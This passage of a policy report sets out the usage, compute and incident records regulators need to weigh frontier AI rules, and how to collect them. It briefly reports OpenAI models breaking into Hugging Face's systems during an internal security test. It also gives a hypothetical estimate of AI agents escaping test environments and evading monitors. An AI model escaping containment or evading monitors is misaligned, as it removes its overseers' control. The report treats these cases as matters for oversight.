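Users could fill some of these gaps because they can see all of their own accounts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with each person's age and gender. The histories contained 202,590 conversations, and personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of them in each country. A regulator could pay a panel of users to share exports from every service they use and list the models they run at home. A few thousand volunteers can't represent every kind of customer, and people who want to hide their use won't sign up. But the exports would show how often people who disappear from one company's records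 appear in another's.

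## Compute records: what is spent on training, research and serving customers

Many duties in frontier AI rules apply while a developer is still training or testing a model, before it has customers and usage records. These duties often cover only models above a certain amount of training compute. A regulator needs compute records to count the models a rule would cover, estimate the cost of the tests and delays it would add, and see whether companies change their plans to avoid being covered.

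### What the analysis needs compute data for

The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may pose systemic risk, while the FRONTIER Act would set its threshold at 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that thresholds of this kind will cover 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. If reviewing each model cost $1 million, the high estimate would mean spending $203 million more than the low one. Records of planned training runs would narrow the range, at least for the coming year.

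The cost of a rule depends on which compute it covers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute spending went to the final training of released models. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The latter two are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, so a rule that added 2 percent to the cost of its final training runs would have cost it about $10 million, compared with about $100 million for a rule that added 2 percent to all of that spending.

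These shares are rough. Much of MiniMax's higher figure comes from one video model, whose training cost could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

Delays have a compute cost too. If a rule held up a training run on 40,000 chips for a week, and each chip rents for $2 an hour, the idle chips would cost $13.4 million. The loss would be much smaller if the developer used them to serve customers in the meantime, so the analyst has to know how the chips were used that week.

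### What the record should hold

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a ready-made specification for compute records. It proposes tracking how each frontier developer divides its compute among pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), two later training stages, evaluation, experiments, internal use and service to outside customers. The breakdown is meant to detect AI systems taking over a developer's research, which should shift compute towards internal use, but a cost-benefit analyst could use it too.

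| Use of compute | What the record holds | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Planned and actual start and end dates, chip type and number, hours, utilisation, parameters, tokens, total FLOP | Which models a threshold catches; what a delay costs |
| Later training stages | The same, plus the model it started from, any teacher model and any generated data | Totals under different accounting rules |
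| Experiments and abandoned runs | Chip-hours and FLOP per month | Cost of a rule that reaches research |
| Testing | Chip-hours per model version, and whether a rule required the test | Compliance cost |
| Internal use | Chip-hours per month, by purpose | Cost of limits on internal use |
| Customer service | Chip-hours per month, by model version | Cost of restricting a released model |

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of their breakdown as moderate to high, because companies probably already track compute closely to control costs and reserve hardware. They expect the main difficulty to be sorting jobs into categories. If an AI agent designs an experiment and then runs it, for example, one company might record the agent's own computing as internal use and another as part of the experiment. They suggest software that tags each job when someone submits it. Their assessment is reasonable,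 but it doesn't come from a trial.

They also rate the data as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively its researchers use them. They recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies, but an agency could not tell from them which models cross a threshold.

The training rows are most useful if the developer files them both before and after the run. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that companies share the expected dates and FLOP in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests a first notice when the company settles its compute allocation, typically three to four weeks before training starts.

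Outside estimates can't replace such a record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025. It got the second figure by subtracting a 40 percent gross margin from $4.5 billion of revenue, which treats compute as the only cost of serving customers. OpenAI's 2024 split may also no longer hold, because the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

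### Working out the FLOP of a training run

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

*Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

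*6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP*

A training run that uses 9.6 × 10^25 operations is 4 percent below a threshold of 10^26. If the developer uses another 10 percent on later training to make the model follow instructions or reason better, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26 and the rule applies.

The formula needs active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. Many large models use only part of their network at a time. If this model stored 2 trillion parameters but used 400 billion per token, entering 2 trillion would give 4.8 × 10^26, five times the correct figure.

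A second method starts from the hardware:

*Training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, 40,000 of them would train the model in the example in about 70 days, using 67 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $134 million. Over the same 70 days, those chips would perform 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation and 1.2 × 10^26 at 50 percent. An agency that knew only the number of chips and days therefore could not tell whether the model crossed the threshold.

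Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both estimates, and the official figure would be the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If one method gave 9 × 10^25 and the other 1.26 × 10^26, the official figure would be 1.06 × 10^26. A large gap between the estimates would also be a reason to ask questions.

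### Which compute counts

Adding up compute is easy compared with deciding what to include. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, sets out its position in its *Issue Brief*. The European Commission (2025) has published guidelines for the AI Act. Erben and colleagues propose a stricter default, which counts compute if it directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

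| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out |
| Training data that a model generates | No specific rule | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Count if it depends on the current state of the model in training |
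| A larger "teacher" model that the new model imitates | No specific rule | Leave out the teacher's own training | Count the teacher's work in labelling data |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent | 30 percent of the reported figure | No detailed tracking of items that add up to less than 20 percent |

Suppose the developer in the example skips the later training but spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP generating private training text, then discards nine tenths of the text. The Commission would count all the compute used to generate it, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. A rule that counted only the compute used for the text the developer kept would give 9.65 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would fall below the threshold.

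Generating training data can take far more compute than the training itself. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took more than 500 times as much compute as learning from it, so an accounting rule that covered only the learning would have missed almost all of the compute used.

Teacher models leave a wider gap. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, and use it to teach a smaller one that needs only 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the United States adopted the Commission's rule on teacher models with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the smaller model would not count as a frontier model. This matters less if the law also covers unreleased models, because the regulator would then learn about the teacher model.

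The Commission has good reasons to leave some compute out. It excludes safety tests because, if they counted, a developer would move closer to the threshold by testing more. It also excludes exploratory research that produces only knowledge, because that compute would be hard to assign to any one model.

The rules will probably keep changing as training methods do. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, lists several differences between the Commission's consultation draft and the final guidelines published only months later. If an agency collects only a total, it will have to request new figures after each revision. Storing each component separately would let it recalculate old totals under new rules and estimate how many more models a proposed rule would cover.

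### Detecting models held just below the threshold

A threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000. Toner and Fist, who ran expert workshops on frontier AI rules, note that many people and businesses split larger payments to avoid this. A developer could similarly shrink a training run or move some of the work into a category that doesn't count toward the threshold.

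Economists use the term "bunching" for a pile-up of cases next to a threshold. To look for it, an analyst groups models by training compute and fits a smooth curve to the number of models in each group well away from the threshold. The curve gives the number of models expected just below the threshold. A surplus there, with a gap just above, suggests that companies have adjusted their models to avoid the rule.

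The test is weak because there are so few developers. Suppose twelve models near the threshold come out in a year, and each has a one in six chance of landing between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. The analyst expects two in that range and finds four. This is only weak evidence of avoidance, because chance alone would produce four or more about one year in eight. With 120 models, a doubling from twenty to forty would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 years.

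Even this overstates what the test can show. Several of the twelve models may come from one company, in which case they aren't independent. Companies that buy the same generation of chips may plan runs of similar size for reasons unrelated to the law. The Commission also allows a 30 percent error in reported compute, so a reported 9 × 10^25 could really be 1.17 × 10^26, an error larger than the range the analyst is examining.

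Comparing each company's plans with what it did is likely to reveal more. If a developer planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 and cut it to 9.8 × 10^25 a month after the government announced a rule, the agency can ask about that decision. The reason may be innocent, because developers also stop runs that aren't improving the model. For comparison, the agency can check how often runs far from the threshold end early. It can also look for a jump in compute that the rules exclude, such as compute used to train teacher models.

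Avoiding the threshold affects both the costs and the benefits of the rule. Customers get a weaker model than they would have had, and the agency does not review it. The smaller model may be somewhat safer, which is a benefit, but an analyst who assumes that every run planned above the threshold will be reviewed will overstate what the rule achieves.

### Checking the developers' figures

Outsiders can't easily verify a developer's own report, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Cloud bills are probably the best check, because another company holds them. Suppose the developer reports 67 million chip-hours for its training run, but its bills for those months cover 90 million. The other 23 million could have gone to experiments and failed jobs, or to a second training run of up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

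The best argument for collecting the whole breakdown instead of training runs alone is that it makes training runs harder to hide. If the categories have to add up to all the chip-hours a company rented or owned, the company can hide a training run only by overstating another category. The agency can check for this by comparing the chip-hours reported for experiments with earlier months, and those for serving customers with the tokens in the usage records.

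A chip inventory limits how much compute a developer could have used. For example, 40,000 H100s can perform at most 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 70 days. But the inventory has to list each chip's user as well as its owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that the compute a developer uses differs from the compute it owns, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. An agency that added up owners' and renters' reports would count the rented chips twice.

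Electricity use is a cruder check. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster needs 56 megawatts. Meter readings could show that a site drew that much power for 70 days, but not whether it was training a model or serving customers.

Undeclared runs are harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Watching only those five would therefore probably leave most chips unobserved. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud providers identify their largest customers, and that regulators keep a database of big clusters, protect whistleblowers, and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. They caution that it is unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to demand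 cloud providers' data. The performance check also could not distinguish a company with a better training method from one that was underreporting its compute.

An agency could also leave the raw records where they are and rely on an independent auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such auditors see confidential information, including compute allocation, if necessary on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The auditor could certify the totals, but the agency would have to trust how the auditor sorted jobs into training, research and serving customers.

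Documents filed for stock-market listings are another source. Denain and Wu found those of the Chinese companies the most useful source, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, reported the start of Anthropic's own listing process in June. However, auditors check such accounts in dollars, and converting dollars to FLOP requires a price per chip-hour and a utilisation rate, which companies have no obvious reason to publish.

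### Credits that inflate spending

Dollar spending is also a poor measure of developers' demand for computing power. By 2025 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. Lee (2026) writes in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* that much of this reportedly came as credits for Microsoft's own cloud service. OpenAI used the credits to train models, and Microsoft recorded the use as revenue. Lee describes similar arrangements between Anthropic and its investors Google and Amazon, and argues that such deals partly manufacture the demand governments cite when they subsidise data centres.

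Suppose a developer receives $1 billion in credits that it can spend with only one provider, and uses them all at list prices. If it would have paid only $600 million in cash for the same computing, its recorded spending overstates the computing's value to it by $400 million. An analyst who used that spending to estimate the cost of a delay would overstate the cost in the same proportion.

Lee doesn't estimate the size of this effect, so "manufactured" may be too strong. Credits aren't free to the developer, which usually gives up shares in return, and the computing does take place. FLOP and chip-hours measure that computing accurately however the company pays for it, so the record should list cash, credits and chip-hours separately. Lee proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission require cloud providers to publish the share of their revenue that comes from companies they have invested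 in, which would at least show the scale of the problem.

The distinction could also determine which developers fall in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A developer that pays largely in credits might be above or below the tier's $10 billion spending threshold, depending on how the agency values those credits.

### Whether training compute is still a good guide to risk

Some researchers doubt that training compute deserves this much attention. When the EU drafted its threshold, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and increasing it reliably produced a more capable model. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that this link has weakened. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built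 on. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Some of the gain came from the extra compute o1 used on each answer, which training FLOP counts don't include.

They add that tools such as web search and coding software make a model more capable without further training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) concludes that laws based on the size of pre-training runs may become less effective just as new risks appear, and recommends that regulators also monitor data, algorithms and the compute that models use when they run. Caputo wrote when pre-training seemed to be stalling. Developers have kept pre-training new models, but his point about the law holds as long as a growing share of improvement comes from sources other than pre-training.

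Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that a threshold should only select models for closer examination, and that tests of those models should then determine what their developers have to do. A measure used this way has to be available before release, hard to falsify and cheap to apply, but it doesn't have to measure danger precisely. Heim and Koessler think no other measure meets these requirements as well as training compute. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers largely agree, and expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute.

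The dispute is about how many dangerous models a compute threshold misses, and neither side has a good estimate. A cost-benefit analysis needs data on training compute either way, because compute determines which companies have to comply. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm the rules would prevent. Analysts have no basis for assuming that a model trained with twice the compute carries twice the risk.

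An agency could directly measure how many models the threshold wrongly excludes by testing a random sample of the models below it each year. If it tested 20 of 100 such models and found two with capabilities that would have triggered safeguards, it could estimate that the threshold had missed about ten, although with a sample that small the true number might be anywhere from two to about thirty. The agency should run those tests with the tools and computing time that a determined user would have. The compute record can help set the amount of computing time if it includes the most computing power that customers and the developer's own staff use on a single task.

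## Deployment and incident records: where models run and what harm follows

Compute records show which models a rule would cover, and usage records show what customers would lose. The benefit side is harder to measure, because a rule that works produces events that don't happen. For everyday harms, an analyst can estimate the benefit by multiplying four numbers:

*Avoided harm = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share the rule would prevent × average loss*

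Suppose customers run 500 million sessions a year with AI agents that can make payments. One session in 100,000 ends in a wrongful payment, the average loss is $2,000, and a rule requiring customers to confirm each payment would prevent 30 percent of wrongful payments. The rule would stop 1,500 wrongful payments a year and save $3 million. Developers can count the sessions, but the other three numbers depend partly on what happens outside their systems. If each could be as low as half or as high as twice the number assumed here, the annual saving could be anywhere from $375,000 to $24 million.

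### What the record should hold

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety finding should apply only to the model version, users, tools, controls and setting that the evaluators examined. The same model may draft emails at one company and screen job applicants at another. Incident rates should be equally specific, so a deployment record should have a separate row for each combination of model version, deployment type and week.

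| Field | What the record holds | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release and withdrawal dates, later changes | Which version was running when harm occurred |
| Access | Staff, testers, paying customers or everyone; countries | Who could cause harm or suffer it |
| Safeguards | Filters, refusal rules and monitoring, with dates on and off | What changed before incidents rose or fell |
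| Autonomy and tools | Whether the model can run code, send messages or spend money without approval | Which permissions go with more harm |
| Sector | Industry and type of task | Where a narrower rule would be enough |
| Amount of use | Sessions or completed tasks, from usage records | The denominator for every rate |
| Misuse bans | Accounts closed, reason, how the company found them | How much misuse the company catches |
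| Incidents | Dates of the event and the report, severity, loss, cause | Rate of harm and average loss |
| Near misses | What nearly happened, and what stopped it | Which safeguards prevent harm |

The record has to cover models that only a developer's staff can use, because one limited to released products would miss incidents that happen during internal testing. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal security test in July 2026.

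Knowing the cause of each incident helps reviewers estimate the third number in the formula, the share a rule would prevent. If they read 200 reports of wrongful payments and judge that a confirmation step would have stopped 60, the share is 30 percent. Such judgements are made with hindsight and ignore how customers adapt, for instance by approving every payment without reading it. Reviewers also need more detail about the cause than a news story provides. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asked companies for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, as far as they could reconstruct them.

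*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as open questions how much a company should report at each stage and how to balance fixed categories with free description. A sensible arrangement would be a short first notice with the version, permissions and safeguards, which the company can look up at once, and a later report on cause and loss, which take longer to establish.

### Counting use as well as incidents

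If an AI agent causes 100 incidents in 10 million sessions one year and 200 in 30 million the next, its incident rate falls by a third, from 10 to about 6.7 per million sessions. Anyone who saw only the count would conclude that the agent had become more dangerous. The rate alone can also mislead, because a rule that prevented a fifth of the incidents would stop 20 in the first year and 40 in the second, so its benefit would double even though the agent had become safer to use.

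*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide and self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of all such conversations fell from 60 to 33 percent.

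These estimates rely heavily on two figures from one company, OpenAI. It had disclosed the share of its weekly users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15 percent, and the rate at which its models responded badly in tests. Mengesha and colleagues applied both figures to all chatbots. The tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the estimated numbers of bad responses are probably too high. Allowing for rough errors in each input, the researchers found only a 59 percent probability that use rose while the rate of harm fell. They also note that a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI prevents, such as when a chatbot talks someone out of suicide.

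Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) made a broader attempt in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents. They combined public incidents, lawsuits and company disclosures into one index and several measures of use into another. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose 3.8-fold and use 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent, or 56 percent a year.

The size of the fall depends on the data used. Trout and colleagues found that OpenAI's content moderation grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while its message volume grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by about 12 percent. Moderation figures also rise when a company looks harder for violations. Incident counts give a chatbot's invented refund policy the same weight as a death, even though Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

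Some harms have a natural unit of exposure, such as miles driven for autonomous vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's records of those miles. Lacking a direct count for deepfakes, it uses the number of people who have bookmarked the main open-source projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is a poor guide to how many deepfakes people make. For agents, completed tasks are probably a better unit than accounts, since one account can run thousands of agents.

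### The incident data available in 2026

The two main public collections of incidents are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Volunteers maintain the database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Both collections depend on news coverage. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual US case of chatbot-related self-harm in the OECD monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of people or conversations affected rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries described large groups of users.

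The collections also include events that no rule on models would prevent. OECD's *RIZAP Employee Uploads Sensitive Customer Data to External AI Service* (2026), an AI-written summary, classifies an employee's mistaken upload as an AI incident, although no fault in the model caused the privacy breach.

Reports that companies must file under state and EU laws should contain better detail. But the California and New York reporting requirements cover only the most serious events at a handful of developers, and neither those reports nor the EU ones have to be made public, according to Mengesha and colleagues. An agency planning a federal rule may therefore not have access to them.

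In their misuse reports, companies count the accounts they ban and the content they remove. A rise in bans can mean more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy. Trout and colleagues had to discard one mass removal of shared links by OpenAI that followed a policy change. It would have made up over 80 percent of the actions the company took on its own initiative in 2024. An agency could distinguish these causes by having reviewers check a random sample of accounts by the same standard every year.

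Governments also collect reports of software vulnerabilities. Bommasani and colleagues describe a US platform through which researchers can report them to participating agencies. If a researcher uses AI to find a vulnerability and an agency then repairs it, that is a benefit of AI, so regulators can't use a rising count of reported vulnerabilities as a measure of harm.

### Japan's surge in breach reports

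Breach reports are a closer measure of harm, and Japan's rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Companies there must notify the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering a breach. From April to 16 October, the commission received 2,094 reports of unauthorised access, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com. El Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) gives 303 reports for September and 830 for the first sixteen days of October, a rise from about 10 a day to 52.

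Many of these reports may describe the same attack. ASCII's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！ あなたが選ぶ2026年の重大サイバー事件トップ5は？* (2026) lists 85 breaches that publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries announced in the first full week of November, and 56 of them came through a single email delivery service. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* reports that one ransomware attack on a cloud provider disabled services for 495 clients.

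One attack on a shared system distorted the incident counts in JIPDEC's *2024年度 個人情報の取扱いにおける事故報告集計結果* (2025), which covers firms with a Japanese privacy certificate. Their reports of unauthorised access fell from 670 to 346 in a year, mostly because many of the firms in the earlier year had been victims of that attack. Without those firms, the number hardly changed.

Duplicate reports don't explain the whole surge in incidents in 2026. MM Research Institute counted 193 incidents in October, 138 percent more than in September, according to TRT Haber's *Financial Times* report. The firm merges repeated reports about the same organisation or service, according to Nippon.com. It may still count each client of a hacked supplier separately.

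Whether AI caused the rise is harder to establish. ITPro's *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* reports that Japan's computer emergency response centre examined attackers' servers and found that the attackers had used AI tools to scan for known weaknesses. In ABC Color's *Una ola de ciberataques en Japón filtra millones de datos* (2026), the head of cybersecurity strategy at the telecoms company NTT said in mid-October that nobody had confirmed AI use in the latest attacks, although it would not surprise her. AI probably helped in many attacks, but nobody has published what share of attacks used it, which models were involved, or how many attacks would have failed without them.

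An analyst needs all three to credit a rule with preventing breaches. Suppose investigators trace the 830 reports to 400 separate attacks, find signs of AI use in 120, and match 30 of those to accounts at one developer. If they judge that 10 of the 30 would have failed without the developer's model, then a safeguard on that model could have prevented at most 10 attacks. Matching attacks to accounts requires investigators to share technical evidence with the developer, and attackers who run a downloaded model have no account to match.

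### A log that links each use to its outcome

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a design for joining such records in medicine. MedLog creates a record each time a person or system uses a medical model. Each record has nine fields: a header with the time and an event number, the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's internal steps, the output, the outcome, and feedback. The event number lets a hospital add the outcome days or weeks later, along with a note on how strong the evidence is that the output affected it.

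Hospitals have tried this kind of logging in four projects in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. In an intensive care unit in Bern, the log held 223,840 records on 212 patients. It showed that 16.5 percent of a warning system's alarms came in the first hour after admission, and that these alarms were no more common among patients who later deteriorated than among those who stayed stable. The hospital stopped sending doctors those alarms. The log also showed that the system's estimate of risk fell when a patient had gone many hours without a laboratory test, even if the patient was about to deteriorate, which staff could not see at the bedside.

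An AI regulator could adopt the event number. A company whose agent sent a wrongful payment could put the number in its loss report, and the developer could use it to look up the agent's version, permissions and safeguards. This would work less well for crime, because a fraud victim never sees the number attached to the criminal's session. The Bern doctor can find the patient's outcome because the hospital both runs the model and treats the patient.

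Logging every use would be expensive and intrusive, so MedLog allows hospitals to sample more heavily where the risk is higher. The analyst then has to correct for the sampling. Suppose a developer keeps all 50,000 sessions that its filters flag and a random 1 percent of the other 10 million. Reviewers find 500 harmful sessions among those flagged and 20 among the 100,000 sampled. Each of those 20 represents 100 sessions, so the true total is about 2,500, or 249 per million sessions. Dividing the 520 harmful sessions found by the 150,000 reviewed would give a rate about fourteen times too high.

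### Measuring how much harm a rule prevents

With linked records, regulators can measure avoided harm using the same difference-in-differences method that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used for trading losses. The comparison is cleanest when a safeguard is phased in. Suppose the developer of the payment agent adds the confirmation step for a random half of its accounts in March and for the rest in June. By May, wrongful payments have fallen from 10 to 6 per million sessions in the first group and from 10 to 9 in the second. The difference between the two declines implies that the step prevents about 3 wrongful payments per million sessions. Over 500 million sessions a year, that is 1,500 wrongful payments, as the analyst first assumed.

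The method can exaggerate the benefit when criminals switch targets. If fraudsters move from protected to unprotected accounts, fraud falls in one group and rises in the other, so the comparison shows a large effect even though total fraud has not changed. Like a staged release, a phased safeguard reveals little about rare harms. If each group would have about five events without the safeguard, halving the risk would prevent only two or three in the protected group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

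US states are trying different approaches. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will rely on its yearly audits, Connecticut has a pilot programme for independent verification, and California has set up a scheme to recognise verifiers without requiring developers to use them. Comparing states could miss the effects of these rules because a developer usually sells the same model in every state. If an Illinois audit leads to a safer model, customers in Ohio get it too, and a comparison of the two states would find no difference, even though the law had worked. Comparing states makes more sense for rules on local users of AI, such as hospitals, schools and employers. For rules on developers, the analyst could compare companies that a law covers with those just outside it, but there are very few of either.

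A duty to report incidents can raise the official count even when real incidents fall. Suppose a new law cuts real incidents from 1,000 to 800 a year and also raises the share that companies report from 10 to 50 percent. The official count would rise from 100 to 400. Staggered start dates also help with this problem. If reporting starts a year before the safeguards become compulsory, analysts have a baseline collected in the same way as the later data. Bank records of fraud losses or hospital records of injuries can serve as a check, because the new duty doesn't affect how those institutions keep records.

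On 1 October 2026, Japan introduced a separate duty for operators of power plants, railways and other key infrastructure to report cyber breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. Those reports should not enter the privacy commission's count directly, but the new law and its publicity may have led some companies to look harder for breaches that month.

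Penalties can reduce the number of incidents reported if companies fear that a report will be used against them. In US aviation, people who voluntarily report safety problems get limited immunity from enforcement, as Bommasani and colleagues note. Reporting delays also make recent months look safer than they were. If companies report only 60 percent of incidents within a month, the latest month's count will be 40 percent too low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* corrects for this by using past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. This correction requires both the date of each incident and the date it was reported.

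### Catastrophes that have not happened

No record can supply the probability of a catastrophe that has never occurred. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, four years without one since ChatGPT's release would rule out only a yearly probability above about 53 percent. That calculation also assumes the risk stays the same from year to year, but the models change every few months. An agency therefore has to use substitutes, and each has serious weaknesses.

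Expert elicitation means asking specialists for a range and combining their answers. Mengesha and colleagues use it for harms without usable data, but they decline to give any estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. Suppose experts think the thirty-day review from the earlier example would cut the risk of disaster by between 0.01 and 10 percentage points. That range spans a factor of 1,000, so the agency would get no estimate under this standard. A range of 3 to 30 points would also be imprecise, but it would be good enough for the decision, because even 3 points exceeds the 2.3 at which the review breaks even.

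The main objection to expert elicitation is that nobody can check the answers and that they depend on who is on the panel. An agency can ask the same experts to forecast things it will soon observe, such as next year's serious incidents, and give more weight to those who forecast well. Relying on this too heavily would be a mistake, since someone who forecasts fraud accurately may know nothing about engineered diseases.

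Near misses provide data about the early steps towards a disaster. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that Mylius has tried fault-tree analysis on AI safety incidents, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that combined to cause it. Suppose AI agents escape from test environments 20 times a year and one escape in ten goes unnoticed for a day. If one in 1,000 of the unnoticed escapes would lead to disaster, the expected number of disasters is 0.002 a year. If one in ten would, the expected number is 0.2. Company records can supply the first two figures, but the answer depends on the third, which nobody has observed. The steps also may not be independent, because a model that can evade one monitor is more likely to evade the next. And a rise in reported near misses may only mean that companies have become better at noticing them.

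Scenarios describe how a disaster might unfold and what it would cost. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and terrorism, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to use them for AI too. They warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew coverage. Insurance prices can't yet supply the probability that these scenarios lack, because most policies that might cover damage by AI agents neither mention nor price it.

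A scenario gives the size of a loss but not its likelihood, and its author has a lot of freedom in choosing which losses to count. The thirty-day review breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.23 percentage points, or of a $3 trillion disaster by 0.008 points. Officials can therefore change this threshold thirtyfold by including a recession if they want the rule, or leaving it out if they oppose it. An agency can limit this by publishing its scenarios, and which losses each one counts, before it estimates what the rule would cost.

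## What United States law allows an agency to demand

No federal statute directs an agency to collect usage, compute and deployment records from frontier developers to weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. An agency that wants these records has to use a power Congress created for another purpose, and that purpose limits what the agency can ask for and who may see the responses.

| Power | Who can use it | Purpose | Reuse in a cost-benefit analysis |
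|---|---|---|---|
| Study orders, section 6(b) of the FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Learning how companies do business | Yes, for the FTC's own rules; other agencies mostly get the published findings |
| Industrial surveys, Defense Production Act | Commerce Department, for the president | Checking that industry can support national defence | Probably, for a security rule; doubtful for others |
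| Statistical surveys | Census Bureau and other statistical agencies | Describing groups of people or firms | Totals, but rarely company rows |
| Subpoenas | Most regulators; committees of Congress | Investigating violations; preparing laws | Only as a by-product |

### Study orders from the FTC

Section 6(b) comes closest to a general power to gather economic evidence. The FTC can order companies to answer written questions or file yearly reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the deals between AI developers and the cloud companies that invest in them. The FTC said its staff report, published a year later, showed that such deals may make it more costly for a developer to change cloud provider, and may give the provider sensitive information that others may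 not have. Commissioner Ferguson dissented from a section of speculation about the deals' effects, but he agreed that the companies' documents had added valuable insights to what was already public.

That study was about partnerships, and it produced no panel of customer accounts. An older FTC programme is a better precedent. In the 1970s the agency required several hundred large manufacturers to file yearly figures for each line of business, for use in economic research. Companies sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the programme in 1978. The FTC later dropped it. A required yearly report on model usage, broken down by product and type of customer, would look much the same legally.

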